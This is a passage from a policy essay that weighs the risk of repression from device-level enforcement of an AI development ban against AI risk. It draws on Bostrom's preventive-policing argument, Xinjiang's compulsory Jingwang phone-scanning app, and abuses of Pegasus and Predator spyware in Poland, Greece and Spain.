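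One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A wanted to go further than MIRI, arguing that researchers would probably discover and publish a method efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. The commenter proposed limiting advanced AI knowledge to people with a security clearance, after an investigation to confirm, among other things, that they were not political extremists. Whatever its purpose, that would be a political test for working in a scientific field, and the government of the day would decide who counted as an extremist.

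One of Plan A's authors replied that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI. Plan A would slow the search for better algorithms but keep the ideas public. This would let outsiders check what the companies are doing, but it would also help efficient methods reach people with small machines. Secrecy would slow that spread but remove the outside check. A third participant raised another weakness of secrecy. If only the American and Chinese governments knew a very efficient method, each could use it without the other's knowledge.

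### What defenders would have to choose if the ban failed

If the ban failed and an efficient method became public, governments could start monitoring personal computers, which MIRI's team calls morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. They could cap or redesign consumer hardware, but old machines would remain dangerous for years. They could also abandon the ban. Scher and colleagues expect leaders to weigh the risk that a covert project will succeed against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

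Yudkowsky and Soares would rather end the ban before it reaches that point. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, a page on the website for their book, says it can't. It argues that keeping humanity just short of superintelligence forever would probably require "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities", and it rejects the idea even if it could be done more gently. Yudkowsky and Soares propose using the decades that a ban provides to raise human intelligence through biotechnology, so that much more capable researchers could solve the safety problem. The ban would then be temporary, but ending it would depend on a second technology that might arrive late or not at all.

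Once home computers could run dangerous training, a government that still wanted to prevent it would have to argue that monitoring was worth the risk of abuse.

### MIRI's reply on authoritarianism

Scher and colleagues at MIRI make a similar argument about their own, narrower scheme. They admit that authoritarians could misuse its central control of AI infrastructure, monitoring of training runs and tracking of researchers, but argue that the present course is far more dangerous. If a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys its makers, they warn, perhaps one to ten people will control the most powerful technology in the world, with little public oversight and few ways for anyone to remove them. They argue that a ban would give societies time to set up institutions able to control the technology.

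They also point out that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, including of Americans, inspects nuclear facilities, and restricts what people may publish about nuclear research. They suggest limiting any new powers by sharing control among several countries, defining the authority narrowly, and making its use transparent.

There is a strong argument that enforcement is the lesser danger. A president who took control of a register of computers would still need police to make arrests and officials to carry out orders, and those people could refuse. Somebody who controlled a superintelligence might not need anyone's cooperation. Governments that depend on ordinary repression also sometimes fall, whereas an AI-based dictatorship might be permanent.

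But the reply compares a ban with a race. It doesn't compare a ban limited to data centres with one that extends to personal computers, and most of the extra danger to dissidents comes from that extension. MIRI's team never claims that the extension would be worth it. The two dangers can also occur together. If a ban failed after governments had built the monitoring system, the country that won the resulting race would have both a superintelligence and a register of its citizens' computers.

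### Bostrom's argument for preventive policing

The best-known argument for watching everybody comes from Bostrom, the philosopher who imagined the freedom tag. His 2019 vulnerable world hypothesis holds that there may be some technology that would almost certainly devastate civilisation if countries kept developing technology under anything like today's policing and international order. One of his examples is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and batteries.

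He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment, which is over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Even halving their number might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how few attackers would be enough. The state would therefore have to spot people preparing an attack and stop them in advance, which he calls preventive policing. He calculated that if constant surveillance cost about $140 a year per person, monitoring everyone on Earth would take less than 1% of world output.

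His argument applies only if the technology lets individuals or small groups cause the devastation, and if the police can notice the preparations in time and tell them apart from lawful behaviour. If the threat comes from rival states, he expects surveillance of citizens to help much less, and thinks it could even make wars worse. The argument supports only the power to stop acts that a very large majority strongly condemns.

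AI does not yet meet the first of these conditions, since training a leading model takes a huge data centre. A training method efficient enough for home computers could change that. Even then, police would struggle to tell AI training apart from other work on a home computer. The argument is therefore a reason to consider device-level enforcement in a future emergency, but only a weak reason to build it now.

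Bostrom himself warned that better social control could help despots protect themselves from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. He also thought people who believed they were always on the record might stop saying anything provocative, and that if a world government fell into the wrong hands, there might be no rival left to show that another system worked better. He did not say whether the benefits outweighed these dangers.

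Two of his observations make the danger look worse. He expected that if terrorists destroyed a few cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, so the fear that got a monitoring system built would weaken the limits on it. He also noted that if a state refused to monitor its citizens, out of respect for their privacy, other countries would regard it much as they now regard a failed state that shelters pirates.

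MIRI's draft also needs universal coverage, because a halt fails if any country can ignore it. A worldwide device system would therefore operate in countries without independent courts or a free press. Careful use of such powers in well-run democracies would be weak evidence of what happened to dissidents elsewhere.

### Comparing the two risks

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates what supporters of the lesser-danger argument have to prove. Suppose the chance that AI causes a permanent catastrophe is 10% without controls, 5% with data-centre controls, and 4% if the controls also cover personal computers. Adding personal computers then lowers the risk by only one percentage point. If lasting political repression is a fifth as bad as the catastrophe, adding them does more harm than good once it raises the chance of such repression by more than five percentage points.

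The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If training had moved to home computers and data-centre controls no longer worked, the device system might account for the whole fall from 10% to 5%. It would then be worth accepting up to 25 extra percentage points of repression risk. Someone who thinks extinction is almost certain without a ban would accept even more, while someone who thinks the danger is invented would accept none.

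Nobody has built superintelligence, so estimates of its danger rest mainly on surveys and theoretical arguments. The danger of repression has a longer record, because governments have already installed compulsory software on phones, bought spyware and shut down the internet. That record can't be used to estimate how much AI risk a ban would remove, but it can help in estimating how much repression enforcement might bring.

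### The questions that divide the views

Four questions about governments separate the people who expect capture from those who think enforcement can stay within bounds.

- Does a stated purpose restrain whoever holds the system? Plan A, MIRI's draft and the proposed exemption for gaming chips all rely on officials staying within a defined scope. Critics such as Ball and 1a3orn expect that scope to widen or the privacy rules to fall away. Cases in which governments accepted a powerful tool for one declared purpose, such as catching terrorists, are a direct test.
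- Does the system add to the powers that governments already have? If a government can already read its opponents' messages and cut off their phones, another way to do so changes little. If it now has to break into phones one at a time, or persuade a company to cooperate, a compulsory function in every device could make repression much cheaper.
- How often do rulers change for the worse? Alexander defends a programme that should be over by about 2040, while MIRI's ban could last for decades. The longer a system lasts, the more governments will inherit it, and a small yearly chance of a bad one adds up.
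- Do safeguards survive such a change? A rule that a new leader can repeal in an afternoon protects people only while nobody wants to repeal it. Safeguards that need the consent of a court, a manufacturer or a foreign government may last longer, unless the new leader can replace the judges, threaten the company or leave the treaty.

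## Does the tool create the repression? Compulsory phone software in Xinjiang

Critics of device-level enforcement expect it to make repression much cheaper, while some defenders doubt it would add much to the powers governments already have. The best-documented test is Xinjiang, in north-western China, where from 2017 police made residents install an Android app called Jingwang Weishi, roughly "Net Guard", which searched their phones for forbidden files.

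About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in Xinjiang. According to Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (May 2019), credible estimates put up to a million of them in "political education" camps. The Chinese government calls the camps vocational training centres and presents its campaign as a response to terrorism. Xinjiang had seen attacks, including the 2014 bombing of a market in Urumqi, the regional capital. When journalists published leaked official papers about the camps, the government dismissed them as "pure fabrication and fake news", according to Inkyfada's *China Cables* (2019).

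### How the app worked

On 10 July 2017 the government of Tianshan, a district of Urumqi, ordered every Android user to install the app, whatever their ethnic group. Officials described this as "self-surveillance". They told neighbourhood committees and employers to post notices with a QR code for the download, and threatened legal action against anyone who refused to delete a flagged file, according to Radio Free Asia's *China Orders Xinjiang's Android Users to Install App That Deletes 'Terrorist' Content*. A product of the same name was offered to families as a filter against pornography and online fraud.

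Police checked phones in the street. Global Voices' *China's Xinjiang Residents Are Being Forced to Install Surveillance Apps* relays a report that residents had ten days to install the app and that anyone caught at a checkpoint without it could face ten days' detention. The report came from a single Twitter account that covers censored news, so the penalty is less certain than the checks. In BuzzFeed News' *China Is Forcing People To Download An App*, a Uyghur writer said that an officer at a petrol station had gone through his wife's phone and installed an app she believed was Jingwang. The officer told her that it would help police find her if she met criminals. The writer said she was "in no position to refuse".

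The Open Technology Fund, an American government-funded programme that supports internet freedom, commissioned a team to take apart the version in circulation in September and October 2017. Whenever somebody opened the app, it went through these steps:

1. It checked for a newer version and, if there was one, prompted the user to install it.
2. It loaded a list of file fingerprints and asked a server for additions to the list.
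3. It read the phone's model, its number, and the unique codes of the handset, the SIM card and the wireless hardware.
4. It searched the phone's shared storage for 19 types of file, including photos, audio, video and plain text, and calculated a fingerprint for each one.
5. It compared these fingerprints with the list, on the phone itself.
6. It sent the phone's identifying details to the server, along with the name, size and fingerprint of any file that matched.
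7. It displayed the matching files and asked the user to delete them.

The auditors found no hidden backdoor. The app scanned only while it was open on the screen, and it didn't use its permission to start when the phone was switched on. BuzzFeed News, following a blog post by the Open Technology Fund, reported that the app sent out information on every file, but the audited code sent only the matches. An engineer trying to protect privacy might well design a scanner the same way, comparing files on the device and reporting only matches. In Xinjiang this design protected people whose phones held nothing on the list, but the police controlled the list.

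The app sent everything unencrypted and accepted unsigned updates, so somebody on the same network could have read a user's data, supplied a malicious version of the app, or framed the user by inserting a false match. Ball feared this kind of weakness in monitored AI chips. Rune Steenberg, a Danish anthropologist who worked in the region, said the police could also frame people by putting material on their phones, and the owners would have no way to prove it.

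Some early reports overstated what the app could do. A source told Radio Free Asia in July 2017 that police had used it to detain ten Kazakh women over a conversation on WeChat, China's main messaging service. The version the auditors examined a few months later could not read chats, so the police more likely learned of the conversation some other way.

### Whoever writes the list chooses the target

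Jingwang used MD5 hashes, which are 32-character fingerprints calculated from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, and almost any change to a file gives a different one. As with fingerprints of banned AI models, the hash doesn't show what the file contains, so the police could switch the program from searching for bomb-making videos to searching for sermons by changing the list.

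Human Rights Watch (2023) analysed a master list of about 50,000 files that the Xinjiang police were looking for and had labelled "violent and terrorist". The list was part of a police database leaked to the news site The Intercept. It included beheadings and films of torture, but also readings of the Quran, wedding songs, a documentary about the Tiananmen Square massacre, and two episodes of a popular Chinese travel show that referred to the war in Syria.

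The database also held the app's results. Over nine months in 2017 and 2018, Jingwang made nearly 11 million searches of 1.2 million phones in Urumqi, a city of 3.5 million people. It found 11,000 matches on 1,400 phones, or about one phone in 860. Human Rights Watch sorted the roughly 1,000 different files that matched:

| Type of file | Share of matched files | Share of flagged phones holding it |
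|---|---|---|
| Common religious material | 57% | 12% |
| Violent or gruesome material | nearly 9% | nearly 42% |
| Calls for violence | 4% | 4% |
| Not identifiable | 28% | 48% |

The two columns differ because a few violent files were on many phones, while the religious files were more varied and spread across fewer phones. One phone could hold several types of file, so the second column adds up to more than 100%. The organisation's headline figure of 57% is accurate as a share of files, but a defender of the programme could fairly reply that more of the flagged phones held violent files than scripture. Neither column shows how many owners were planning an attack. Some of the gruesome files on the master list appear to show killings by Mexican drug cartels, and owning such a video is weak evidence of its owner's intentions.

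Nobody outside the police could have checked the list by looking at the app. The Berlin security company Cure53 examined a related program, BXAQ (also known as Fengcai), which police installed on travellers' phones at the border. It copied contacts, call records and text messages, and it too compared files with a list of fingerprints. Cure53's *Analysis-Report Chinese Police App “BXAQ” 03.2019* (2019) explains that the testers could see the fingerprints but could not tell which files they came from. Human Rights Watch learned more only because somebody had leaked the police's own file names and labels. By 2019 the border app's list had 73,314 entries, including almost all of the earlier 50,000. The police had added more than 21,000 files in about a year without having to announce any of them.

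Uncertainty about what was forbidden gave residents a reason to keep quiet. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Nurmuhemmet said that people didn't know which apps or web pages counted as unlawful, and that he had never seen any of the forbidden content himself.

An AI regulator might also start with fingerprints, but they would soon stop working, because anyone could make a trivial change to a banned model's weights and the file would no longer match. The regulator would then have to inspect files or computations directly, which takes deeper access than Jingwang had.

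### The police system behind the phone checks

Jingwang's results went into a police database that the company Landasoft had built for Urumqi. Xinjiang also had a region-wide system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), supplied by a subsidiary of the state military contractor CETC. Researchers do not know exactly how all the systems were connected. But according to The Intercept's *Millions of Leaked Police Files Detail Suffocating Surveillance of China's Uyghur Minority* (2021), police at checkpoints plugged phones into a scanner nicknamed the "anti-terrorism sword", and the data went to the IJOP.

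Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app that officers used to communicate with the platform and had Cure53 examine it. Cure53's *Analysis-Report Chinese Police App “IJOP” 12.2018* (2018) lists 24 findings and classifies four as proven human rights violations. Other suspicions did not hold up, such as a theory that the app compared book titles with a list of banned works. Neither organisation logged in to the central system, so their work shows what officers had to record and investigate but not exactly how the platform selected people.

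Officers recorded details such as a person's height, blood type, car, bank account, religion and political status. The platform also drew on phone locations, identity checks, electricity meters and petrol stations. It alerted officers when somebody used an unusual amount of electricity, drove a car registered to another person, stayed abroad "too long", or left their home district without permission. Behaviour that counted as suspicious included "often avoiding using the front door", being related to someone with a new phone number, and using any of 51 internet tools, such as WhatsApp and several virtual private networks, though using them was not a crime under Chinese law.

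An alert reached an officer as an "investigative mission". The officer questioned the person or their relatives, often searched a phone, filled in a form and decided whether the police should look further. For people picked out at a checkpoint, the app listed three possible responses: collect information, hold the person for interrogation, or arrest them immediately. One woman living abroad said that police found WhatsApp on her husband's phone when he went back to Xinjiang. He explained that new phones in his country came with it installed, and she sent him the receipt they demanded, but the authorities still took him to a camp.

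Human Rights Watch thought much of the system ran on simple rules, such as investigating anyone who drove a car registered to someone else. But the officials who applied these rules had little reason to be lenient, because the app scored them on how well they completed their tasks and the authorities detained officials they suspected of disloyalty.

In 2018, the platform directed police in Urumqi to investigate a WeChat group offering free travel, because many of its members were relatives of prisoners. Police picked up one man who had never heard of the group. They wrote that he had "good behavior" and was not suspected of anything. They still confiscated his phone and arranged for a trusted official to visit and watch his household, apparently because of his eldest sister's religious activities.

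One of the leaked official bulletins known as the China Cables, dated 25 June 2017, gives figures for a single week. According to the Irish Times' *China Cables*, it reported that the platform had flagged 24,412 "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps, a figure also reported by the ICIJ, the journalists' consortium that obtained the papers. Officials held another 706 on criminal charges, put 2,096 under preventive surveillance, and listed 5,508 as "temporarily unable to be detained". That leaves 419 people, under 2%, whom officials might have cleared. The bulletin describes these outcomes as the result of "verification work", so officials did review the cases, but the review rarely helped the person under suspicion.

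### What the software added

The mass detentions began before Tianshan ordered residents to install the phone app, Jingwang. Officials sent 15,683 people to camps in a week that ended fifteen days before the order. On 27 June 2017, a district of Urumqi had also told people to bring their phones, laptops and portable drives to a police post for scanning. Jingwang automated part of a search the police were already doing by hand.

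Forbidden files also seem to account for a minority of detentions. Human Rights Watch (2020) obtained a leaked list of over 2,000 detainees from Aksu, a prefecture in Xinjiang. Its later analysis found that the authorities held about 10% of them for downloading or sharing forbidden recordings or videos, or for being related to someone who had. One prefecture's list can't represent the whole region, but it suggests that many of the same people would have been sent to the camps without file scanning. The IJOP probably mattered more, because it could flag people for their travel, relatives or electricity use. But police and officials still had to visit the people it flagged, and the leadership had to decide to build the camps.

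Police could search phones by hand nearly as often as the app did. In one week of April 2018, officers in Qidaowan, an Urumqi neighbourhood of about 30,000 people, put 2,057 people's phones through the scanner and recorded "No suspects". At the same rate, police would have checked about 240,000 people a week across the whole city, while Jingwang averaged about 280,000 searches a week (11 million in nine months). Qidaowan may not have been typical, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that in Urumqi the app added less to police searches than its total implies.

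That was possible only because Qidaowan had 40 street-corner police stations. Few countries could pay for so many, and a government with fewer police would gain much more from software. Jingwang narrowed 1.2 million phones to 1,400 for police to check, and a small force could have followed up on those.

The app still depended on police to make people install and keep it. Hand searches of phones were unpopular, and police reports record complaints from people whose phones officers had checked three times in a night. Some residents switched to older phones to avoid the trouble, but that could also attract attention, because the IJOP alerted officers when a phone dropped off the network or somebody used a phone registered to another person. One woman abroad said that her mother had bought a new SIM card with her brother's identity card to call her, and that the authorities detained them both.

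AI enforcement built into a chip could require much less of this policing. A chip that needs a current licence to work would enforce the rule automatically, and its owner could not avoid monitoring by deleting an app or leaving it closed. Jingwang also could not disable a phone remotely. Officials in Xinjiang instead restricted people at checkpoints, where an alarm sounded when somebody on the blacklist scanned an identity card. One former detainee said that police had told him to stay away from public places and that the list changed every day. If officials could also disable devices, they could punish people without sending anyone to find them.

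Xinjiang alone can't show how many people the authorities would have detained without these systems. Statistical studies that compare surveillance and protest across many places are better suited to that question.

### Phone checks since 2021

The detailed evidence about Jingwang dates from 2017 to 2019, and it is unclear whether the police in Xinjiang still require the app. They may need it less now, because the crackdown had already imprisoned an estimated half a million people as of September 2022. Elsewhere, the authorities have continued to treat the contents of phones as evidence of disloyalty.

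In Tibetan areas, Human Rights Watch (2025) counted more than 60 reported arrests since 2021 for phone and internet offences. The arrests typically concerned "banned content" on a phone or contact with people outside China, including relatives. The Record's *Chinese police ensnaring Tibetans over phone and internet activity* mentions a man arrested in 2022 for setting up a WeChat group to celebrate the birthdays of elderly monks. The total number of arrests is unknown because the government publishes no figures for political offences. In March 2026 Human Rights Watch (2026) asked world leaders to press for information about 45 known detention cases in Tibet, though some of the detentions it described followed public protests rather than phone searches.

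Human Rights Watch links the Tibetan arrests to mass phone searches and compulsory apps with built-in surveillance. In 2023 it judged that police were searching phones by hand, both in Tibet and when looking for people who had protested against the government in December 2022. Officers who can order people to unlock their phones don't need a fingerprint list to find a photograph or a foreign contact.

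The authorities also continue to buy surveillance equipment for Xinjiang. *The Paper Trail of Repression* (Introvigne 2026) describes a study by C4ADS, a Washington research group that searched government purchasing records for contracts containing at least two of 165 surveillance terms. It found 368 such contracts in Xinjiang, 55 of which named a police bureau as the buyer. The search would miss the most sensitive contracts if officials did not publish them, and a contract for cameras does not show whether phones are monitored.

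A change in national rules may matter more in the long run. China's 2018 regulations on police internet inspections mainly covered internet providers and organisations that use networks. According to Radio Free Asia's *中国公安新规瞄准个人 手机数据恐遭公安查阅* (2026), new rules that took effect on 1 October 2026 explicitly allow inspections of individuals. Police may view and copy relevant information, and larger police departments may test systems remotely for weaknesses. Some inspections may cover "network ideological security". A lawyer who spoke to the broadcaster under a pseudonym said it was unclear how the power to copy data would apply to private phones, and it is too early to know how police will use it. Still, in eight years, inspections aimed mainly at organisations have come to include individuals, the same kind of expansion that critics of AI controls fear.

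### How far the comparison goes

Tianshan's order listed "illegal religious content" among Jingwang's targets from the start, and Chinese law defined extremism broadly enough to cover "abnormal" beards and some baby names, so nobody had to repurpose the app for repression. Jingwang is good evidence of what compulsory monitoring can do when a government wants to suppress a population, but it doesn't show how often governments turn a neutral system to that use. China's health codes, which began as a public health measure, are more relevant to that question.

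Device-level AI enforcement would also begin with a different kind of list, one of AI models or patterns of computation, and somebody would have to decide to add a sermon or a political film. In Xinjiang the same people chose the targets and ran the police. If an AI regulator kept those jobs separate, a minister would need at least one more person's cooperation to target dissent.

The authorities in Xinjiang described one programme, "Physicals for All", as purely a health scheme. It required residents to give DNA and have their faces and voices recorded, and documents that The Intercept obtained indicate that it was part of the policing system. Officials may have started using a real health scheme for policing, or they may have presented a police scheme as a health scheme from the start, and residents had no way to find out which.

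Chinese law already restricted much of what happened. Human Rights Watch points out that only criminal investigators could search a phone, and only for a specific case and with a warrant. It interviewed former residents of Xinjiang and found no sign that officers ever produced a warrant. The police answered only to the Communist Party, so residents who knew the law had no independent court where they could invoke it.

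## Do rules about purpose hold? Commercial spyware such as Pegasus

A government that extended AI enforcement to personal devices would be promising that officials would use the system only against forbidden AI work. Commercial spyware, which secretly takes over a chosen person's phone, is a better test of such promises than Jingwang. The police in Xinjiang never broke a promise about Jingwang, because the order that made the app compulsory already listed religious content among its targets. Spyware companies say they sell only to governments, for use against serious crime and terrorism. Dozens of governments, many of them democracies, have bought phone-hacking tools on those terms.

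### What Pegasus gives its operator

The best-known commercial spyware is Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group. The European Parliament's PEGA committee of inquiry spent a year studying it and its rivals. According to the Parliament's *Report of the investigation of alleged contraventions and maladministration* (2023), an operator can read messages as they arrive, follow the phone's calls and location, and switch on its microphone and camera, and the owner is very unlikely to notice.

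A conventional wiretap records conversations from the day it starts, but spyware can retrieve old messages, files and passwords too. PEGA concluded that a judge's start date and time limit therefore give the target little protection. The operator can also use stolen passwords to impersonate the owner. Spyware leaves few traces, and even when someone finds it, proving who ordered the attack is very difficult.

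Spyware appeals to police partly because encrypted messaging has made ordinary interception much less useful, while spyware can read messages on the phone itself (Feldstein and Kot, 2023, *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?*, Carnegie Endowment). NSO's competitors include Cytrox, which makes Predator; Paragon, which makes Graphite; and Candiru. Researchers found that operators in Egypt had put both Pegasus and Predator on the phone of one opposition politician, Ayman Nour.

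### Who was supposed to enforce the promise

In principle, the buyer's courts, the seller and the seller's government could each hold a customer to the agreed purpose. Under a 2007 law, Israeli companies need a licence from the Ministry of Defense to export spyware. This gives Israel a great deal of influence, since 56 of the 74 governments in Carnegie's inventory bought from firms based in Israel or connected to it.

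Israel often used that influence for foreign policy. Feldstein and Kot report that Israel blocked Ukraine from buying Pegasus and stopped Estonia from using it against Russian targets, reportedly because officials feared a confrontation with Russia. Smalley (2026), in *NSO Group had ‘full access’ to data collected through spyware*, reports that NSO suspended its contract with Saudi Arabia over the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, and that Israeli officials pressed the company to restart it.

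Israel normally requires a human rights assessment before it licenses a sale, but it didn't require individual assessments for EU members because it assumed membership was guarantee enough. That makes the EU a useful place to test the promise, because buyers there also had courts, elections and a free press.

### Who bought

Feldstein and Kot count at least 74 governments that obtained spyware or phone forensics from commercial firms between 2011 and 2023. They class 44 as autocracies and 30 as democracies. The world had roughly 90 of each at the time, so about half of autocracies and a third of democracies appear in their count.

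Unlike spyware, phone forensics equipment copies the contents of a phone the police have already seized, so they can't use it to secretly follow an exile abroad. It can be just as intrusive, though, and its use has spread far beyond serious crime. More than 2,000 American law enforcement agencies have bought it, and some have used it in cases of shoplifting and graffiti. This didn't require a political motive, because the police had the equipment and few rules limited the cases in which they could use it.

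Feldstein's (2022) *Commercial Spyware Global Inventory* also misses purchases that nobody exposed, because its entries come from the press and from watchdogs such as Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. A government that bought spyware quietly and used it only against drug traffickers might never appear. Dividing the number of known abusers by the number of governments in the inventory would therefore make abuse look more common than it is.

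### How many European buyers misused it

This problem affects PEGA's figures less, because the number of buyers came from the seller, NSO. By NSO's account, it had sold Pegasus in at least 14 EU countries before its contracts with two of them ended. People generally assume those two were Poland and Hungary, but neither NSO nor Israel has confirmed it.

Polskie Radio (2023) reported that the committee condemned abuses in Poland, Hungary, Greece and Spain. EUbusiness reported that the full Parliament added Cyprus when it adopted its recommendations a month later. Cyprus was involved mainly as an export base for spyware companies, and the Greek scandal involved Predator, so neither country belongs in a rate for Pegasus.

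| Measure of political misuse | States | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pegasus: Poland, Hungary, Spain | 3 of at least 14 buyers | about 21% |
| Any spyware: the same three and Greece | 4 of 27 EU members | about 15% |
| Any spyware, with Cyprus included | 5 of 27 EU members | about 19% |

The lower two rows rely on PEGA's assumption that authorities in every member state use spyware in some way. Italy would now add to those rows. Graham, Roberts and Bansal (2025) write in *Mythical Beasts*, a study for the Atlantic Council, that the Italian government used Graphite against human rights defenders.

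Roughly one in five of the 14 EU governments that bought Pegasus is known to have used it against political opponents or critics within about six years of buying it. With so few countries, the figure is very uncertain. If the 14 were a random sample of similar governments, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 51%.

### Undercounting and selective reporting

Secrecy almost certainly makes the rate too low. National authorities gave PEGA little or no information about what they had bought, and some refused to comment, citing national security. The committee relied largely on leaks, press reports and the phones of people who already suspected something. If outsiders discovered misuse in only half of the countries where it happened, the real figure would be six in 14, or 43%. An incomplete list of buyers would make the rate too high. With three abusers among 20 buyers, it would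 be 15%.

Selective reporting matters more when estimating what share of *targets* were political. In 2021 a group of news organisations obtained 50,000 phone numbers that NSO's customers may have selected. They identified about 1,000 people, including more than 600 politicians and officials, 189 journalists and 85 human rights activists. But reporters can recognise a minister's number much more easily than a drug dealer's, so those proportions show very little about the other 49,000 numbers.

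WhatsApp produced a better sample when it investigated a May 2019 attack that used its service to target phones with NSO's software, because it examined the whole attack, including targets no journalist had heard of. It counted about 1,400 devices and found that more than 100 belonged to human rights defenders and journalists, according to Space War's *WhatsApp sues Israeli firm NSO over cyberespionage* (2019). That is at least 7%, and including opposition politicians and lawyers would raise the share.

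Polish prosecutors allege that the former government used Pegasus to surveil 578 people, and by December 2026 they had given 44 people the legal status of victims. If all 44 were among the 578, the share is about 8%, which is close to WhatsApp's figure. The match may be a coincidence, and the share could rise as the investigation continues.

Both figures suggest that most targets may have been the kind of people the sellers had in mind. That is some comfort to a citizen with no political role, but much less to an opposition party, because watching a few dozen well-chosen people is enough to learn its plans.

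### Poland: misleading the courts

Poland's Central Anti-Corruption Bureau bought Pegasus in 2017, when the national-conservative Law and Justice party was in power. By law, the bureau may be financed only from the state budget. PEGA found that 25 million zloty came instead from the Justice Fund, which exists to help victims of crime. A parliamentary committee approved a change to the fund's financial plan at a deputy justice minister's request, and members later said that nobody had mentioned spyware. The bureau bought Pegasus through a Warsaw company, and the government denied the purchase until January 2022.

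The known targets include people with close knowledge of the opposition's thinking. Citizen Lab found that Pegasus had run at least 18 times between September and December 2019 on the phone of Roman Giertych, the lawyer of the opposition politician Donald Tusk. Poland held a parliamentary election that October. Krzysztof Brejza, who was running the main opposition campaign, was also hacked, and state television broadcast doctored versions of his messages. Tusk, then President of the European Council, says the government also monitored him, his wife and his daughter.

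Polish courts had to approve this kind of surveillance. WP Wiadomości's *Ściśle tajna opinia ws. Pegasusa ujawniona* (2026) reports that Magdalena Sroka, who chaired a Polish parliamentary inquiry, said the authorities misled the courts and aimed the system at judges and prosecutors rather than spies or terrorists. *Szpiegowali adwokata Pegasusem bez zgody sądu i ukrywali to w dokumentach* (Zielińska, 2026) reports that in June 2026 prosecutors charged three of the bureau's officers with allegedly surveilling a lawyer without a court's consent and hiding it with false documents. All three deny guilt.

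Little of this would have come out without a change of government. When PEGA visited Poland in 2022, ministry representatives refused to meet it. Law and Justice lost power in 2023, Tusk became prime minister, and in April 2024 the prosecutor general set up a special investigation team.

The inquiry's final report reached parliament on 1 December 2026, more than nine years after the purchase. Sroka named four men as politically responsible: the former justice minister Zbigniew Ziobro, two former heads of the bureau, and the former prosecutor Bogdan Święczkowski, whose 2017 legal opinion allowed police to use such software under certain conditions. Monroy (2026), in *Pegasus scandal in Poland*, counts nine suspects in three sets of proceedings and 11 referrals to prosecutors. Ziobro received asylum in Hungary, then fled to the United States. Poland has asked for his extradition.

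Some caution is needed because Donald Tusk, the prime minister who ordered the investigation, is also one of the main victims and a rival of the accused. Law and Justice politicians call the inquiry political revenge. But the forensic evidence from Giertych's phone doesn't depend on Tusk's government, since Citizen Lab published it while Law and Justice was still in office. Wojciech Klicki, vice-president of the digital rights group Panoptykon, made a different criticism, telling naTemat.pl's *Raport o Pegasusie i co dalej?* that the report should lead to changes in the law. Punishing the old officials would not stop new ones from using the same powers.

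The investigation also found that Poland had never fully controlled its own system. Smalley (2026) writes in *Spyware manufacturer had access to data harvested by former Polish government* that, according to experts from the domestic intelligence agency, NSO alone controlled the server that infected phones. The bureau lacked the passwords to many administrator accounts, and the collected data left Poland through servers abroad. While updating the system remotely, NSO could change the software and its settings without interrupting surveillance.

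Prosecutors have no proof that NSO looked at any particular case, though Tusk wrote in December 2026 that the company had "full access" to the information. The experts did establish that Polish officials had bought a tool they could neither fully inspect nor stop someone else from altering, and that alone is a serious problem for anyone designing a control system.

### Greece: a legal wiretap beside an illegal one

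The known targets of Predator in Greece included Thanasis Koukakis, a financial journalist, and Nikos Androulakis, a member of the European Parliament who became leader of the opposition party PASOK.

The Greek intelligence service had also tapped both men's phones by conventional means, with a prosecutor's approval and on national security grounds. It monitored Androulakis in 2021, while he was campaigning for the party leadership and during the same months as the Predator attack. Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis had placed the service under his own office after taking power in 2019. He later called the wiretap on Androulakis legal but wrong. Nobody has publicly explained what threat Androulakis was supposed to pose.

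Koukakis asked the Greek telecommunications privacy authority in 2020 whether anyone was listening to his calls. In March 2021 parliament changed the law so that the authority could no longer tell people about surveillance carried out for national security. Koukakis learned of the Predator infection only in 2022, when Citizen Lab examined his phone.

The head of the intelligence service and the prime minister's closest aide resigned in August 2022. The government has always denied buying or using Predator. In July 2024 a Supreme Court prosecutor found no evidence that any state agency had used it. This disappointed the victims, who pointed to the overlap between the two kinds of surveillance. In February 2026 an Athens court convicted four people connected with the spyware's sale, none of them government officials. One was Tal Dilian, the founder of Intellexa, the alliance of companies behind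 Predator.

The evidence that the state misused spyware is therefore weaker in Greece than in Poland. The overlap is suspicious, but it doesn't prove who ran Predator. The conventional wiretaps are better documented, and they show that a prosecutor accepted "national security" as a reason to listen to a politician and a reporter.

### Spain: a purpose broad enough to include opponents

Spain is the hardest of the three cases to classify. More than 65 people connected with Catalonia, including elected officials and members of civil society, were targeted with Pegasus or Candiru's spyware between 2017 and 2020. Feldstein and Kot think the Spanish government probably chose them because they supported Catalan independence.

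The head of Spain's intelligence service told a closed parliamentary committee in May 2022 that it had monitored 18 of these people and that a judge had approved each case. One was Pere Aragonès, who had since become president of Catalonia. The government dismissed the intelligence chief days later. Nobody has officially explained who hacked the other 47 or more.

Defenders of the Spanish service can reasonably argue that a state may investigate officials who break the law, as the Catalan government did in 2017 when it held an independence referendum in defiance of the Constitutional Court. But most supporters of independence were doing nothing illegal, and Pegasus exposed every private conversation on a target's phone, including those with family, lawyers and party colleagues. The judge's approval shows that at least some of the surveillance followed the rules, but not that the rules kept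 spyware out of politics.

In May 2022 Spain's government revealed that somebody had also used Pegasus on the phones of its prime minister and defence minister. A judge shelved the case in 2023 because Israel had not answered requests for help, then reopened it in 2024 with evidence from France. In July 2026, Φραντζής's *Σκάνδαλο Pegasus* reported on an investigation by 14 news organisations that described Morocco's use of Pegasus against targets ranging from journalists to the Spanish government. A rule that only governments may buy a tool does not stop one government from using it against another.

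### Controls on the sellers

PEGA could not punish anyone. The Parliament adopted the committee's recommendations by 411 votes to 97, but they were not binding, and only the European Commission can propose EU laws. According to Monroy, conservative parties also had a proposed moratorium on spyware removed from the report. The United States took more forceful action against the companies.

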